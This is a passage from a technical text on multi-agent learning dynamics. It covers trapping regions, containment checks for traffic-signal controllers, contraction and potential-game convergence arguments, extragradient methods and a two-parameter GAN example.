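Czechowski and Oliehoek applied Algorithm 2 to a four-junction network like the one described earlier, with a 60-second cycle and 200 metres between neighbouring junctions. They simulated the network in SUMO, an open-source program that models individual vehicles. Vehicles drive straight through each junction. One vehicle enters every ten seconds on each outer lane, except on the road through the northeastern and northwestern junctions, where one enters every five seconds. This uneven demand prevents the learning dynamics from having trivial symmetries.

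One episode is two hours of simulated traffic. A controller's reward is minus the total time vehicles spend on the lanes leading into its junction. To estimate the slope of this reward, the controller compares the rewards from its current split and from one 0.1 seconds longer. (The printed formula subtracts the two rewards in the wrong order for a learner meant to shorten queues, which is probably a misprint.) The step size is γ = 10⁻⁶, a value that worked well when one junction learned and the others stayed fixed.

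The candidate region was the road authority's box, [20, 40]⁴. A grid with five values per coordinate puts 125 points on each of the eight faces, 1,000 in total, and F pointed inward at all of them. Czechowski and Oliehoek also ran four learning trajectories of 500 steps each from the region's boundary. All four moved into the interior and stayed there.

The check took about half an hour on 32 processors, while each trajectory took about eight hours on one. The check therefore used about 16 hours of processor time, twice as much as one trajectory, which fits the 1,000 evaluations it needed compared with 500 for a trajectory. It finished sooner because all its samples can run at the same time, whereas each step of a trajectory has to wait for the one before. Czechowski and Oliehoek describe the check as much more efficient because of this shorter running time.

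Czechowski and Oliehoek conclude from the successful check that every trajectory starting in the region stays there and that the region contains a learning equilibrium. The published results do not prove this. They omit both L and the smallest sampled inward speed m\*, so a reader cannot tell whether the condition of Theorem 4 holds. The experiment is still good evidence of containment, because a large area of outward movement on a face would probably have included at least one of that face's 125 sample points.

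The condition would also be hard to meet with this grid. If the grid includes the edges of the box, its values are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 seconds. The points farthest from any sample are then the centers of the grid cells, about 4.3 seconds from the nearest sample, so L must be below m\*/4.3. L must also be at least m\*/10, because each F_k must change from at least m\* to at most −m\* over the 20 seconds between opposite faces. Theorem 4 could therefore apply only if L were less than about 2.3 times its smallest possible value.

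There are two ways to relax this requirement. One is to use a finer grid with nine values per coordinate, which halves D but requires almost six times as many evaluations. The other is to use a separate constant for changes along the face, as in the duopoly. For traffic, this constant would measure how strongly one controller's slope depends on the splits at the other three junctions. It could be much smaller than L if the junctions affect each other only weakly, but we would still need to establish a bound on it. The small step size is less of a concern, since by the 1/L argument 10⁻⁶ is safe for any L up to a million.

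### More agents, more faces

With five values per coordinate, each face has 5^(N−1) samples, which is 125 for four controllers and almost 2 million for ten. The ten-controller box has 20 faces, so the check needs about 39 million evaluations. At the speed of the traffic experiment, these would take about 70 years of processor time, even if simulating ten junctions took no longer than simulating four.

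The samples also become less informative as N grows, because the middle of a grid cell gets farther from its corners. In a box with equal sides, the distance D is √(N−1)/8 times the side length. At N = 17 this is half the side length, so Theorem 4 requires L to be below 2m\* divided by the side length. But L is always at least that large, because F_k has to change sign between opposite faces. So with 17 or more coordinates, five samples per direction can never satisfy the theorem with the full Lipschitz constant.

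A neural network with thousands of adjustable weights has far too many parameters for either algorithm. Czechowski and Oliehoek point out that an agent may use a large pre-trained network and retrain only its last layer while in use, so relatively few parameters count towards N. They also suggest exploiting symmetry among the agents, as in mean field games, where many identical agents follow the same learning rule. Suppose ten identical agents affect each other only through how many of them choose each setting. On one face, the other nine agents have 5⁹ combinations of settings, but these give only 715 different sets of counts. Since the agents are identical, checking the two faces of one agent is enough, which takes 1,430 evaluations instead of 39 million.

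They also suggest using coordination graphs, which record which agents directly affect each other. If each junction in a city grid responded only to its four neighbours, 625 samples per face would be enough, however large the city. A hundred junctions would then need 125,000 evaluations. Real congestion can spread further than one junction, so a designer would have to show that the effect of more distant junctions is smaller than the margin.

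### Checking only the corners

In some systems, F_k is known to always rise, or known to always fall, as each other agent increases its parameter. The lowest inward speed on a face must then be at a corner, and the signs of the effects determine which one. One evaluation per face is enough, so the whole check takes 2N evaluations. In the duopoly, for example, each firm reduces its output faster when its rival produces more, so firm 1's lower limit is hardest to maintain when firm 2 produces as much as possible. Czechowski and Oliehoek use the same argument to prove containment for a small adversarial learning system. If the traffic controllers affected each other in this way, eight evaluations would replace the 1,000 samples, but nobody has shown that they do.

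Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems*, use a more general version of this idea. They require a decomposition function d(x, x̂), which takes two joint policies and equals F(x) when both are the same. Its component d_k must never fall when another agent's parameter in x rises, and must never rise when any parameter in x̂ rises. For a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, it follows that

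F_k(x) ≥ d_k(a, b) on the lower face of coordinate k, and

F_k(x) ≤ d_k(b, a) on the upper face.

The isolation inequalities therefore hold if d_k(a, b) is positive and d_k(b, a) is negative for every k. Checking this takes 2N numbers, whatever the dimension of the faces. For firm 1 in the duopoly, we can use d₁(x, x̂) = 0.5 − 2x₁ − 0.2x̂₂, which gives d₁(a, b) = 0.14 and d₁(b, a) = −0.12. Their magnitudes are exactly the lowest inward speeds on the firm's two faces. Abate and Coogan work in continuous time, where d_k(a, b) ≥ 0 and d_k(b, a) ≤ 0 are enough. With strict inequalities, the result also holds for learners that take steps no larger than 1/L.

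A designer can construct a decomposition function automatically from bounds on the derivatives of F, but the resulting bounds on F can be very loose. In one of Abate and Coogan's examples, F₁ is x₂² + 2. When x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the true minimum is 2. The automatic construction, with derivative bounds that cover the larger interval from −5 to 5, gives a lower bound of −7.75, which has the wrong sign. A decomposition function they built for this example gives 1.75. A box may therefore trap learning even if one decomposition function fails to prove it. Splitting the faces as in Algorithm 1 and bounding each piece separately may help, since the bounds usually tighten as the pieces shrink.

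The method can also find smaller regions. Starting from a box that passes the test, Abate and Coogan move its corners a and b in the directions given by d(a, b) and d(b, a). The box either shrinks or stays the same, every box along the way is forward invariant, and every trajectory from the first box approaches the final one. Running the same test with time reversed can identify a box that trajectories never enter from outside. In their case study, a two-variable system with bounded disturbances ends up in the square [−1.36, 1.36]², and trajectories that start outside [−0.59, 0.59]² never enter it. A designer could use such a box to show that learners starting outside it stay away from a bad equilibrium inside.

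### Balls for quadratic systems

*A Convex Optimization Approach to Compute Trapping Regions for Lossless Quadratic Systems*, by Liao, Heide and colleagues (2024), avoids both sampling and subdivision for one class of systems. In these systems, F is the sum of a constant, a linear part and a quadratic part that is always perpendicular to x. The quadratic part can therefore turn the joint policy around the origin but cannot change its distance from it. One example is Edward Lorenz's chaotic weather model, which three gradient learners with suitable losses can reproduce.

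Whether the system has this kind of trapping region depends on a matrix whose entries change with the choice of a centre point. If the matrix is negative definite for some centre, the distance from that centre falls everywhere outside a certain ball. The centre can be found by solving a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem with a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Such problems are convex, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local one. It can also prove that no suitable centre exists when that is the case. A second semidefinite programme finds the smallest ball around the chosen centre that contains every point where the distance is not falling. For the Lorenz model, this ball has a radius of about 39, compared with 101 from an earlier formula.

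Liao and colleagues tested systems of 3 to 669 variables, built from copies of the Lorenz model mixed together by a random rotation. For the larger systems, computing time grew roughly as the fourth power of the number of variables, so doubling the variables made it about 16 times as long. They describe about 100 variables as manageable on a standard desktop computer. By comparison, Algorithm 2 would need 5⁹⁹ samples on each face for 100 coordinates.

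Their definition of a trapping region also differs in that the ball must attract trajectories from every starting point and time is continuous. At some points on the boundary of the smallest ball, a trajectory's distance from the center is momentarily constant, so learners that take finite steps need a slightly larger ball and a small enough step size. A ball also lacks a box's advantages for independent learners.

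### Tools from neural network verification

Software for verifying neural networks solves a similar problem, calculating limits on a network's outputs for a given box of possible inputs. Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer, while CROWN uses linear functions as limits, which are often tighter. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) combines such limits with Abate and Coogan's approach. It approximates a controller with a neural network and follows a single trajectory of a larger system to enclose all the states the controlled system can reach.

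*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) instead builds the network so that two ordinary evaluations are enough to bound its outputs over a box. The paper proves that if the network is a difference of two increasing functions, the tightest bounds this method can give are as wide as the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, x² has a range of 0.25, but it falls by 0.25 and then rises by 0.25, so the best bounds are 0.5 wide, twice the actual range. Training can reduce this excess by making the network's output rise and fall less. If a designer trained such a network to imitate a traffic simulator, a proof about the network would apply to the simulator only with a bound on the difference between the two.

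In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) check whether a box is forward invariant for a machine controlled by a neural network. They use α,β-CROWN, a verification program that tries to prove that a function maps every point in an input box into a target region. If the function is one update of the system, and T is both the input box and the target, a successful proof shows that T is forward invariant. For learners, the function would be x + γF(x), which includes the actual step size, so the check would need no separate limit on γ. A proof with a slightly smaller box as the target would show that T is a trapping region. The program returns true, false or unknown, and it stops after a time limit, so a tangency cannot keep it running forever.

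A highly nonlinear system is unlikely to have a box-shaped invariant set in its original coordinates, so Song and colleagues train a second, invertible neural network to find new coordinates in which a fixed cube looks invariant. During training, they follow sample points for a few steps and penalise those that leave a slightly smaller cube. They choose some of the sample points because they deviate the most. The samples only help find the coordinates, and the verifier α,β-CROWN then proves invariance. The method found invariant sets in all 45 test systems. A comparison method found none, but Song and colleagues had adapted it from a problem in which the controller can change during the search.

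Changing coordinates can prevent independent learners from checking their own limits, because a cube in coordinates that mix several agents' parameters generally does not correspond to a separate interval for each agent. The test systems also had controllers with fixed weights, whereas in multi-agent learning the weights are the coordinates of the box, and there may be thousands of them. No direct follow-up to the 2023 paper appears to have applied any of these tools to a larger group of learners.

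*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts agents' actions instead of checking the learning rule. Each agent has a shield that allows only certain actions, and a verified contract between the shields ensures that every joint behaviour they allow meets a shared safety requirement. This guarantee holds whatever policies the agents learn, so it does not require a Lipschitz constant or a small step size. But the shields have to operate for as long as the agents do, and they do not constrain the agents' parameters.

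## When contained learning also converges

A box can satisfy the isolation inequalities by a wide margin even though almost nothing inside it converges. This happens in the two-agent game with coercive losses that Letcher constructed. Letcher does not discuss trapping regions, but the gradients in the paper are simple enough for us to check a box by hand. Agent 1's learning direction is

F₁ = x − x⁵ − y + xy⁴/(2(1 + x²)²) + x³/(1 + y²)

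On the face x = 2 of the square [−2, 2]², the inward speed is −F₁, which equals

30 + y − y⁴/25 − 8/(1 + y²)

With y between −2 and 2, the last three terms subtract at most 2, 0.64 and 8, so the inward speed is at least 19.36. (Its true minimum, near y = −0.06, is about 21.97.) The learning operator is unchanged by a quarter turn about the origin, so the other three faces have the same minimum. Within the square, F₁ changes with x at a rate of at most 81, so by the 1/L argument the square is a trapping region for every step size up to about 0.012, which includes the 0.01 used in Letcher's experiments.

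The only equilibrium in the square is the origin, which repels nearby trajectories. In continuous time, the distance from the origin grows everywhere else in the unit disc, so no other trajectory can converge to it. Each one instead approaches a closed loop that lies outside the unit circle and inside [−1.5, 1.5]². A larger margin would not change this, because the isolation inequalities apply only to the faces of the box. To prove convergence, we also need information about learning in the interior.

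### When each agent's own effect is strongest

In the Cournot duopoly, a direct calculation proves convergence. Take two runs from different starting points, and let u₁ and u₂ be the current differences between them in the two firms' outputs. One update changes these differences to

u₁ ← (1 − 2γ)u₁ − 0.2γu₂ and u₂ ← (1 − 2γ)u₂ − 0.1γu₁

If γ is at most 0.5 and d is the larger of |u₁| and |u₂|, the new |u₁| is at most (1 − 1.8γ)d and the new |u₂| is at most (1 − 1.9γ)d. Each round therefore multiplies the larger difference by at most 1 − 1.8γ. A run that starts at the equilibrium, about (0.226, 0.239), stays there, so every other run must approach it.

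With γ = 0.5, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor of ten each round. With γ = 0.0025, the cautious limit that Czechowski and Oliehoek report for this example, the same bound guarantees a tenfold reduction only after about 510 rounds.

The calculation works because each firm's direction depends more on its own output than on its rival's. In general, suppose that throughout the box F_k falls as x_k rises, and does so faster than the combined rates at which it changes with all the other coordinates. In symbols, for some positive c and every k,

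−∂F_k/∂x_k ≥ c + Σ_{j≠k} |∂F_k/∂x_j|

If γ is at most 1 divided by the fastest own rate, one update multiplies the largest coordinate difference between any two joint policies in the box by at most 1 − cγ. The comparison of own and cross effects thus makes the update a contraction, and the isolation inequalities ensure that it maps the closed box into itself. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the box therefore contains exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory that starts in the box converges to it.

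For gradient learners, this condition also implies that each agent's reward is strictly concave in each of its own parameters separately. If every agent has a single parameter, none can gain by moving elsewhere in its interval, so the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the box.

Each agent can check its own part of the condition without knowing how the others learn, as with the isolation inequalities. The agents can also use different step sizes and update at irregular times, because shrinking boxes around the equilibrium form the nested sequence that the theorem on asynchronous computation requires.

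Learners can also converge without staying within their bounds. At γ = 0.8, the duopoly still converges from every starting point, since the larger difference falls by at least 24 per cent per round. But if the firms start at (0.15, 0.1), firm 2's output jumps to 0.328 in the first round, above its limit of 0.3.

For the four traffic controllers, we know only that the slopes had the right signs at the sampled points on the faces. To apply the contraction argument, a designer would have to bound, throughout the box, how strongly each controller's slope responds to its own split and to the other three splits. Learning might still converge if the contraction condition failed, as it does for small steps in the earlier game with costs f₁ and f₂.

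### A measure of progress that the agents share

In a potential game, F is the gradient of a single function P, so the agents all climb P even if none of them has access to it. The argument for a single loss then applies without assuming compact sublevel sets, because the learners cannot leave the convex trapping region. With γ below 2/L, each round raises P by at least a fixed multiple of ‖F(x)‖². P has a maximum on the region, so these gains have a finite sum and F(x) must approach zero. If the equilibria in the region are isolated, the joint policy converges to one of them, and the starting point can affect which one.

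The duopoly meets this condition as well, after a change of weights. If we count firm 2's profit twice, the two cross effects become equal and the function

x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² − 0.5x₁ − x₂

falls along every continuous-time trajectory until the firms reach the equilibrium.

Reinforcement learning usually also involves a state that the agents' actions change over time, such as the queues at each junction. In a Markov potential game, there is a function Φ of the joint policy and the starting state that changes by exactly as much as an agent's expected total reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. The traffic controllers with a shared cost are again an example. Policy-gradient learners in such a game jointly perform gradient ascent on Φ, and the same argument applies. A game can be a potential game in each state separately without being a Markov potential game, because the agents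 may disagree about which state they want to reach next.

If the agents in a Markov potential game adjust their action probabilities directly and play visits every state, a learning equilibrium in the interior is also a Nash equilibrium. This is because each agent faces a single-agent problem once the others' policies are fixed, where a policy with no direction of improvement is optimal.

Agents can also share a measure of progress when their interests conflict. A game is strictly monotone if

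(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) < 0

for any two different joint policies x and y. This holds if the matrix S, the part of the game's second derivatives that moves agents towards or away from an equilibrium, is positive definite throughout a convex region. The antisymmetric part A can be as large as it likes. In continuous time, the distance from the equilibrium always falls, however fast the joint policy also turns around it.

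Learners that take finite steps need a stronger version, in which the left-hand side is at most −μ‖x − y‖² for some positive μ. Each round then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by at most 1 − 2γμ + γ²L², which is below 1 if the step size γ is less than 2μ/L². For example, the xy game with the penalties 0.05x² and 0.05y² has μ = 0.1 and L ≈ 1, which gives the step limit of about 0.2 found earlier. The contraction test fails for this game because the cross effects, which are 1, exceed the own effects, which are 0.1.

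An analyst must find the equilibrium before measuring the distance to it. For games in which S is positive definite everywhere, Letcher mentions an alternative measure, the length of F, which falls with every small enough step. Letcher also lists other special cases of global convergence, including zero-sum games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and zero-sum games that satisfy a two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires each agent's squared slope to be at least a fixed positive multiple of what the agent could still gain by changing only its own policy. It rules out flat places where an agent stops although it could do better.

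### Two agents with one parameter each

If two agents have one parameter each, their joint policies are points in a plane, and in continuous time their trajectories cannot cross. This limits their long-run behaviour. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) starts from the classical Poincaré-Bendixson theorem. The theorem states that if smooth motion in the plane has finitely many equilibria, every bounded trajectory approaches an equilibrium, a closed loop, or a set of equilibria joined by trajectories that run from one to another.

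A trapping region guarantees a bounded trajectory. In Letcher's game the only equilibrium is repelling, so trajectories cannot return to it and can only approach the closed loop.

To prove convergence, we have to exclude the loops. A standard test, due to Bendixson, uses the sum

∂F₁/∂x₁ + ∂F₂/∂x₂

which is the rate at which learning expands a small patch of joint policies. A closed loop keeps the same area inside it as the points move around. If the sum is negative throughout a region without holes, that area would have to shrink, so the region contains no loop. The same reasoning excludes closed chains of equilibria and connecting trajectories. Two contained agents with finitely many equilibria must then converge in continuous time.

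For gradient learners, each term of the sum is the curvature of one agent's reward in its own parameter. The test therefore applies if each agent's reward is strictly concave in its own parameter, however strongly the agents affect each other. In Letcher's game the sum is 2 at the origin and about −155 at the corners of the square, so the test does not apply. If the sum changes sign, an analyst can use Dulac's extension, which repeats the test after multiplying F by a positive function. Multiplying F this way changes how fast the joint policy moves but not its path.

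The theorem does not cover large steps, with which even the one-coordinate congestion model described earlier can be chaotic.

### Many players who each depend on one other

With three or more coordinates, continuous learning can also be chaotic. Czechowski and Piliouras rule out chaos for games with any number of players in which each player has two actions and its payoffs depend on the action of at most one other player, its predecessor. The payoffs themselves are unrestricted. Jordan's game is an example, because each of its three players tries only to choose a different action from one other player.

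The players use the family of learning rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied. Each player i keeps a score z_i, the accumulated payoff of its first action minus that of its second, and plays the first action more often as the score rises. Since the payoffs depend only on the predecessor, the scores obey

ż_i = V_i(z_{i−1})

For players arranged in a ring, the proof relies on a theorem by Mallet-Paret and Smith. If each coordinate responds only to itself and the one before it, and the response to the previous coordinate is never zero, bounded trajectories have the same three possible outcomes as in a plane. If a player's response is zero, its score changes at a constant rate, so it either stays fixed or grows without bound.

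A connected game of this kind can contain only one ring, because two rings could be linked only through a player with two predecessors. The other players follow the ring directly or indirectly, without affecting it. If the ring repeats with some period, a follower's score changes by the same amount each period. That amount must be zero for the score to stay bounded, so the follower repeats with the same period.

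Czechowski and Piliouras simulate a ring of four players, two of whom try to match their predecessors while the other two try to differ from theirs. Some trajectories approach the mixed equilibrium or a closed loop around it, but almost all starting points appear to lead to one of two pure equilibria, where every player wins. Czechowski and Piliouras also reproduce a chaotic game with three players and two actions each, in which players depend on more than a single predecessor. Chaos can therefore return if we drop the restriction on who affects whom.

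If the payoffs in a ring meet an additional condition, the learners' total payoff, averaged over time, is provably at least as high as at the worst Nash equilibrium. When no player has a dominant action, there is an equilibrium at which each player earns only what it could guarantee itself against any opponent. Learners whose regret vanishes earn at least this much in the long run, even if they never converge.

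This result does not start from a trapping box, and these learning rules cannot have one. Whether player i's score rises or falls does not depend on the score's own value, so with the predecessor's score fixed, it cannot rise on the lower face of a box and fall on the upper face. But the theorem of Mallet-Paret and Smith also allows each coordinate to respond to its own value, so it can cover rules that gradually discount old payoffs, and those rules can have trapping boxes.

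Suppose the players in Jordan's game use exponential weights, a rule in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the scores fade at rate λ. Then

ż₁ = −tanh(z₂/2) − λz₁

and the other two scores obey the same equation with the players' numbers shifted. The first term always lies between −1 and 1, so the box [−1/λ, 1/λ]³ satisfies the isolation inequalities for every positive λ. The only equilibrium is at zero, where each player plays both actions equally often.

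If λ is above ½, each player's own effect outweighs its predecessor's and all trajectories converge. Between ¼ and ½, trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium converge, but the contraction argument no longer applies to the whole box. Below ¼, small deviations from the equilibrium grow in all but one direction, so almost no trajectory converges, although chaos is still impossible.

### Steps that shrink

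Several of these results concern continuous time, while real learners update in discrete steps. Learners whose steps shrink towards zero follow the continuous system more and more closely, but the steps must not shrink too fast. A single learner with F(x) = −x and step size γ = 0.5/t² in round t, starting from 1, stops at about 0.36 instead of at the equilibrium, because its step sizes add up to too little. The step sizes must therefore have an infinite sum, as with γ = 1/t.

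The comparison with the continuous system also requires the joint policy to stay bounded, which a trapping region guarantees. Within the region, F is bounded and Lipschitz, so each step departs from the smooth curve by an amount proportional to γ². Covering a fixed amount of continuous time takes a number of steps about proportional to 1/γ, so the total error over that time is proportional to γ and vanishes as the steps shrink. A convex region that traps learning at one step size also does so at every smaller one, because a shorter step ends on the line between the starting point, which is in the region, and the end of the longer step, which is in its interior.

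In the long run, the joint policy can approach only points that are recurrent, in Conley's sense, for the continuous system. If the only such points in the region are isolated equilibria, the learners converge to one of them. This condition holds in strictly monotone games, in potential games with isolated equilibria, and in two-agent systems that pass Bendixson's test.

With shrinking steps, the agents therefore converge when the continuous system does, but not otherwise. In Letcher's game, they would keep going around the loop, more and more slowly. If a lap takes six units of continuous time and γ = 1/t, each lap takes about 400 times as many rounds as the one before, so the agents may appear to have settled.

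Letcher also describes a related result by Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher for a broad family of methods with shrinking steps and random errors. These methods can converge, with probability as close to one as desired, to attracting sets that do not consist of critical points.

Learners often converge with small constant steps. If every small deviation from an equilibrium dies out exponentially in continuous time, it also dies out with a small enough constant step. Convergence can fail if the pull toward the equilibrium weakens faster than the distance to it shrinks. If the learners also rotate around such an equilibrium, each finite step adds an outward error that can exceed the pull, however small the constant step is.

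### Algorithms that look ahead

A designer who can change the learning algorithm may obtain convergence in games where plain gradient steps fail. One example is extragradient, which applies the direction found at a trial point from the original position:

x̃ = x + γF(x), then x ← x + γF(x̃)

In the xy game, the trial point is a little farther around the circle. The learning direction at that point, applied from the original position, points slightly inward. Each round, the squared distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − γ² + γ⁴. With γ = 0.1, the distance after 1,000 rounds is about 0.7 per cent of its starting value, whereas plain simultaneous steps spiral outward.

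The same idea works in every monotone game, including those where S is only positive semidefinite. If x\* is an equilibrium and γ is below 1/L, then

‖x_new − x\*‖² ≤ ‖x − x\*‖² − γ²(1 − γ²L²)‖F(x)‖²

so the agents get closer to the equilibrium in every round in which F is not zero. This is convergence of the joint policy itself rather than of its average. Zero-sum games whose payoffs are linear in each player's policy, such as matching pennies, are monotone in this sense, although learners with hard limits on their policies also need to project each step back into the permitted set.

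Extragradient requires all agents to take their trial steps together and then evaluate F again. Optimistic gradient learning avoids this by using the previous round's direction to predict the next one:

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ(2F(x_t) − F(x_{t−1}))

Each agent needs to remember only its own last direction, which makes the method suitable for independent learners. In the xy game with step size γ = 0.1, it approaches the equilibrium at nearly the same rate as extragradient. However, it converges only when γ is below about 0.58, compared with 1 for extragradient.

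A new algorithm changes the update map, so a designer has to check again that the region traps learning. For extragradient in a box, Czechowski and Oliehoek's formula is sufficient, although they derived it for plain steps. If γ is below m/(LM), the trial point stays in the box and is at most γM farther from a face than the original point. This lowers the guaranteed inward speed by at most γLM, which is less than the margin m, so the final step also stays inside.

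But looking ahead does not guarantee convergence outside monotone games. With small steps, both optimistic learning and extragradient fail to converge in Letcher's zero-sum game with a repelling origin. With larger steps, extragradient can stop at a point where the agents' gradients are not zero. This happens when the trial step lands exactly on the equilibrium, where the update direction is zero, so the agents do not move. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) note in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* that random errors in the updates can also remove the advantage of looking ahead in zero-sum games.

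### Convergence to a set of actions

Boone and Mertikopoulos ask which sets of policies attract learners, whether or not play settles on a single policy. In games with finitely many actions, they choose a subset of allowed actions for each player and consider the set of all joint policies that use only those actions. This set is closed under better replies if each of a player's allowed actions earns that player strictly more than every excluded action, whatever allowed actions the others use.

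For example, suppose two players of matching pennies can also quit. The winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If only one player quits, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. If both quit, each gets 3. The set in which both players use only heads and tails is closed under better replies, because against heads or tails a player gets at least −1 by playing either and −2 by quitting. The single policy in which both quit is also closed, because a player who switched to heads or tails would get 0 instead of 3.

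Their main theorem concerns regularised learning, the kind of score-and-penalty rule that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied, but with estimated payoffs. The penalty must be steep enough that no action's probability ever reaches zero. Under mild limits on the errors in the estimates, the allowed set is stable and attracting if and only if it is closed under better replies. With random errors, this means that players who start close enough to the set stay near it and approach it with a probability as high as desired.

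The proof tracks the score of each excluded action relative to each allowed one. Near a closed set, the excluded action has a lower expected payoff, so its relative score keeps falling and its probability approaches zero. If some excluded action is at least as good as an allowed one against some allowed play, its score may not fall behind, so learning does not reliably eliminate it.

In the matching-pennies example, quitting is worse than both heads and tails as long as the opponent quits less than a quarter of the time. So if both players use exponential weights and know their expected payoffs, the joint policies in which each player quits with probability at most 0.2 form a trapping region within the space of possible policies. From there, each player's probability of quitting goes to zero, so the joint policy converges to the allowed set. It does not converge to a point in that set, because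 the probabilities of heads and tails do not converge.

How fast an excluded action disappears depends on the penalty and on the sum of the step sizes so far. With exponential weights, the distance from the set falls exponentially in this sum, so with constant steps it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per round. With the Tsallis penalty, which is based on the square roots of the probabilities, the distance falls as one over the square of the sum. With a quadratic penalty, which is not steep, players drop the excluded actions completely after finitely many rounds. These rates hold even for players who observe only the payoffs of the actions they took.

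Boone and Mertikopoulos also prove that, under stricter conditions on the steps and errors, the set of limit points of regularised learning is almost surely resilient. A set is resilient if, for every policy a player might switch to, it contains some joint policy from which that switch would not benefit the player. The result holds in every game, but resilience rules out little, because a resilient set can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. A set closed under better replies excludes such actions if it is minimal, meaning it contains no smaller closed set.

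Every game has at least one minimal closed set, and each contains a Nash equilibrium. If the set is a single policy, that policy is a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who changes policy alone gets a lower payoff. But the whole policy space is also closed under better replies, so closure alone may not narrow down the players' behaviour.

The payoffs determine these sets, so a designer cannot choose them as a road authority chooses a box. Suppose each of four traffic controllers randomised among green times of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds, and the authority wanted to exclude 10 and 50. The three middle settings would form a closed set only if each gave a controller a better reward than both 10 and 50, for every combination of middle settings at the other junctions. Checking this with an accurate simulator would take 297 simulations: 81 with all four controllers at middle settings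 and 216 with one of them at 10 or 50. The check needs no Lipschitz constant, because the rewards of randomising controllers are averages of the simulated rewards.

The resulting guarantee would also be weaker than containment in [20, 40]⁴. With a steep penalty, a controller that started near the closed set would choose 10-second greens less and less often, but the probability would never be exactly zero. The authority therefore needs to restrict the controllers to [20, 40]⁴ if even one 10-second green is unacceptable.

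## Generative adversarial training: contained but not convergent

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn against each other. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic data, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator scores both synthetic and real data, and adjusts its weights so that synthetic data scores high and real data scores low. The generator adjusts its own weights so that its output scores lower. A GAN is therefore a two-agent game, and its joint policy is the list of all the weights in both networks.

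The usual objective is

L(θ, ψ) = E[f(D(G(z)))] + E[f(−D(x))]

where G(z) is the generator's output for a random input z, x is a real item, D is the discriminator's score and E stands for an average. The generator's weights θ move to lower L, and the discriminator's weights ψ move to raise it. The original GAN uses f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). The Wasserstein version uses f(t) = t, together with a limit on how steeply the discriminator's score may change. At the ideal equilibrium, the synthetic data have the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator scores all of them zero.

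### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this game to one parameter per player. All the real data are the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives an item x the score ψx. The game is called the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. Its learning operator, with the generator first, is

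F(θ, ψ) = (−f′(θψ)ψ, f′(θψ)θ)

and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). With f(t) = t, it is the xy game under other names.

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator at ψ = 0. The discriminator raises its slope ψ because this gives the synthetic item a higher score, and the positive slope pushes the generator down towards 0. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator moves past it. At θ = 0 the real and synthetic data are identical, so the discriminator gains nothing by flattening its slope. It starts to do so only once θ is negative.

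At the equilibrium, the Jacobian of F has the eigenvalues ±f′(0)i. Their real parts are zero, so the linear terms neither shrink nor enlarge a small deviation. Mescheder and colleagues show that θ² + ψ², the squared distance from the equilibrium, stays constant in continuous time for every f. A simultaneous step multiplies it by 1 + γ²f′(θψ)². For the original loss, f′(0) is ½, so with γ = 0.1 the squared distance grows by about 0.25 per cent a round near the equilibrium, compared with 1 per cent for the Wasserstein loss. With alternating steps, their simulations oscillated in stable cycles. Giving the discriminator several updates for each generator update did not produce convergence either.

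### Why the plain version has no trapping region

Mescheder and colleagues do not discuss trapping regions, but the earlier comparison of areas for the xy game rules out a trapping region of any shape or size for the Wasserstein loss without a slope limit, whatever the step size. If a region trapped the learners, each update would shrink its area. But simultaneous steps enlarge every area, and alternating steps preserve it, however many steps each player takes per turn.

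For simultaneous steps, a second argument covers every f that Mescheder and colleagues allow. Any compact region has a point farthest from the equilibrium, and the update moves that point even farther away, so it leaves the region.

The area argument does not apply to Wasserstein GANs when the programmer enforces the slope limit by resetting ψ to the nearest value between −1 and 1 after each step, because resetting collapses a patch of joint policies onto the limit. This keeps ψ within bounds, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that learning still does not converge in general if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. The discriminator's best slope is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so ψ would have to jump from one limit to the other each time the generator passed the data.

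### A penalty that makes boxes possible

Czechowski and Oliehoek modified the Dirac-GAN so that it has trapping regions. Their two agents control ψ and θ and have the losses

L₁ = ψ⁴ + εψθ and L₂ = θ⁴ − εψθ

where ε is a small positive number that sets how strongly the agents affect each other. Apart from a change of sign in one parameter, the terms with ε are the Wasserstein Dirac-GAN. The fourth powers are penalties on large parameters. The learning operator is

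F(ψ, θ) = (−4ψ³ − εθ, −4θ³ + εψ)

and the only equilibrium is again (0, 0).

Consider the square [−a, a]². On the face ψ = a, the inward speed is 4a³ + εθ, which is lowest at the corner θ = −a, where it equals 4a³ − εa. By symmetry, the other three faces have the same minimum. The margin is therefore a(4a² − ε), and the square is a trapping region for small enough steps exactly when

ε < 4a².

Czechowski and Oliehoek ran Algorithm 1, which repeatedly halves the faces, and their results fit this rule in every case but one. They do not state the rule themselves.

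| Box | Values of ε reported as trapping | Value of ε reported as failing | Limit from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.05 | below 0.04 |
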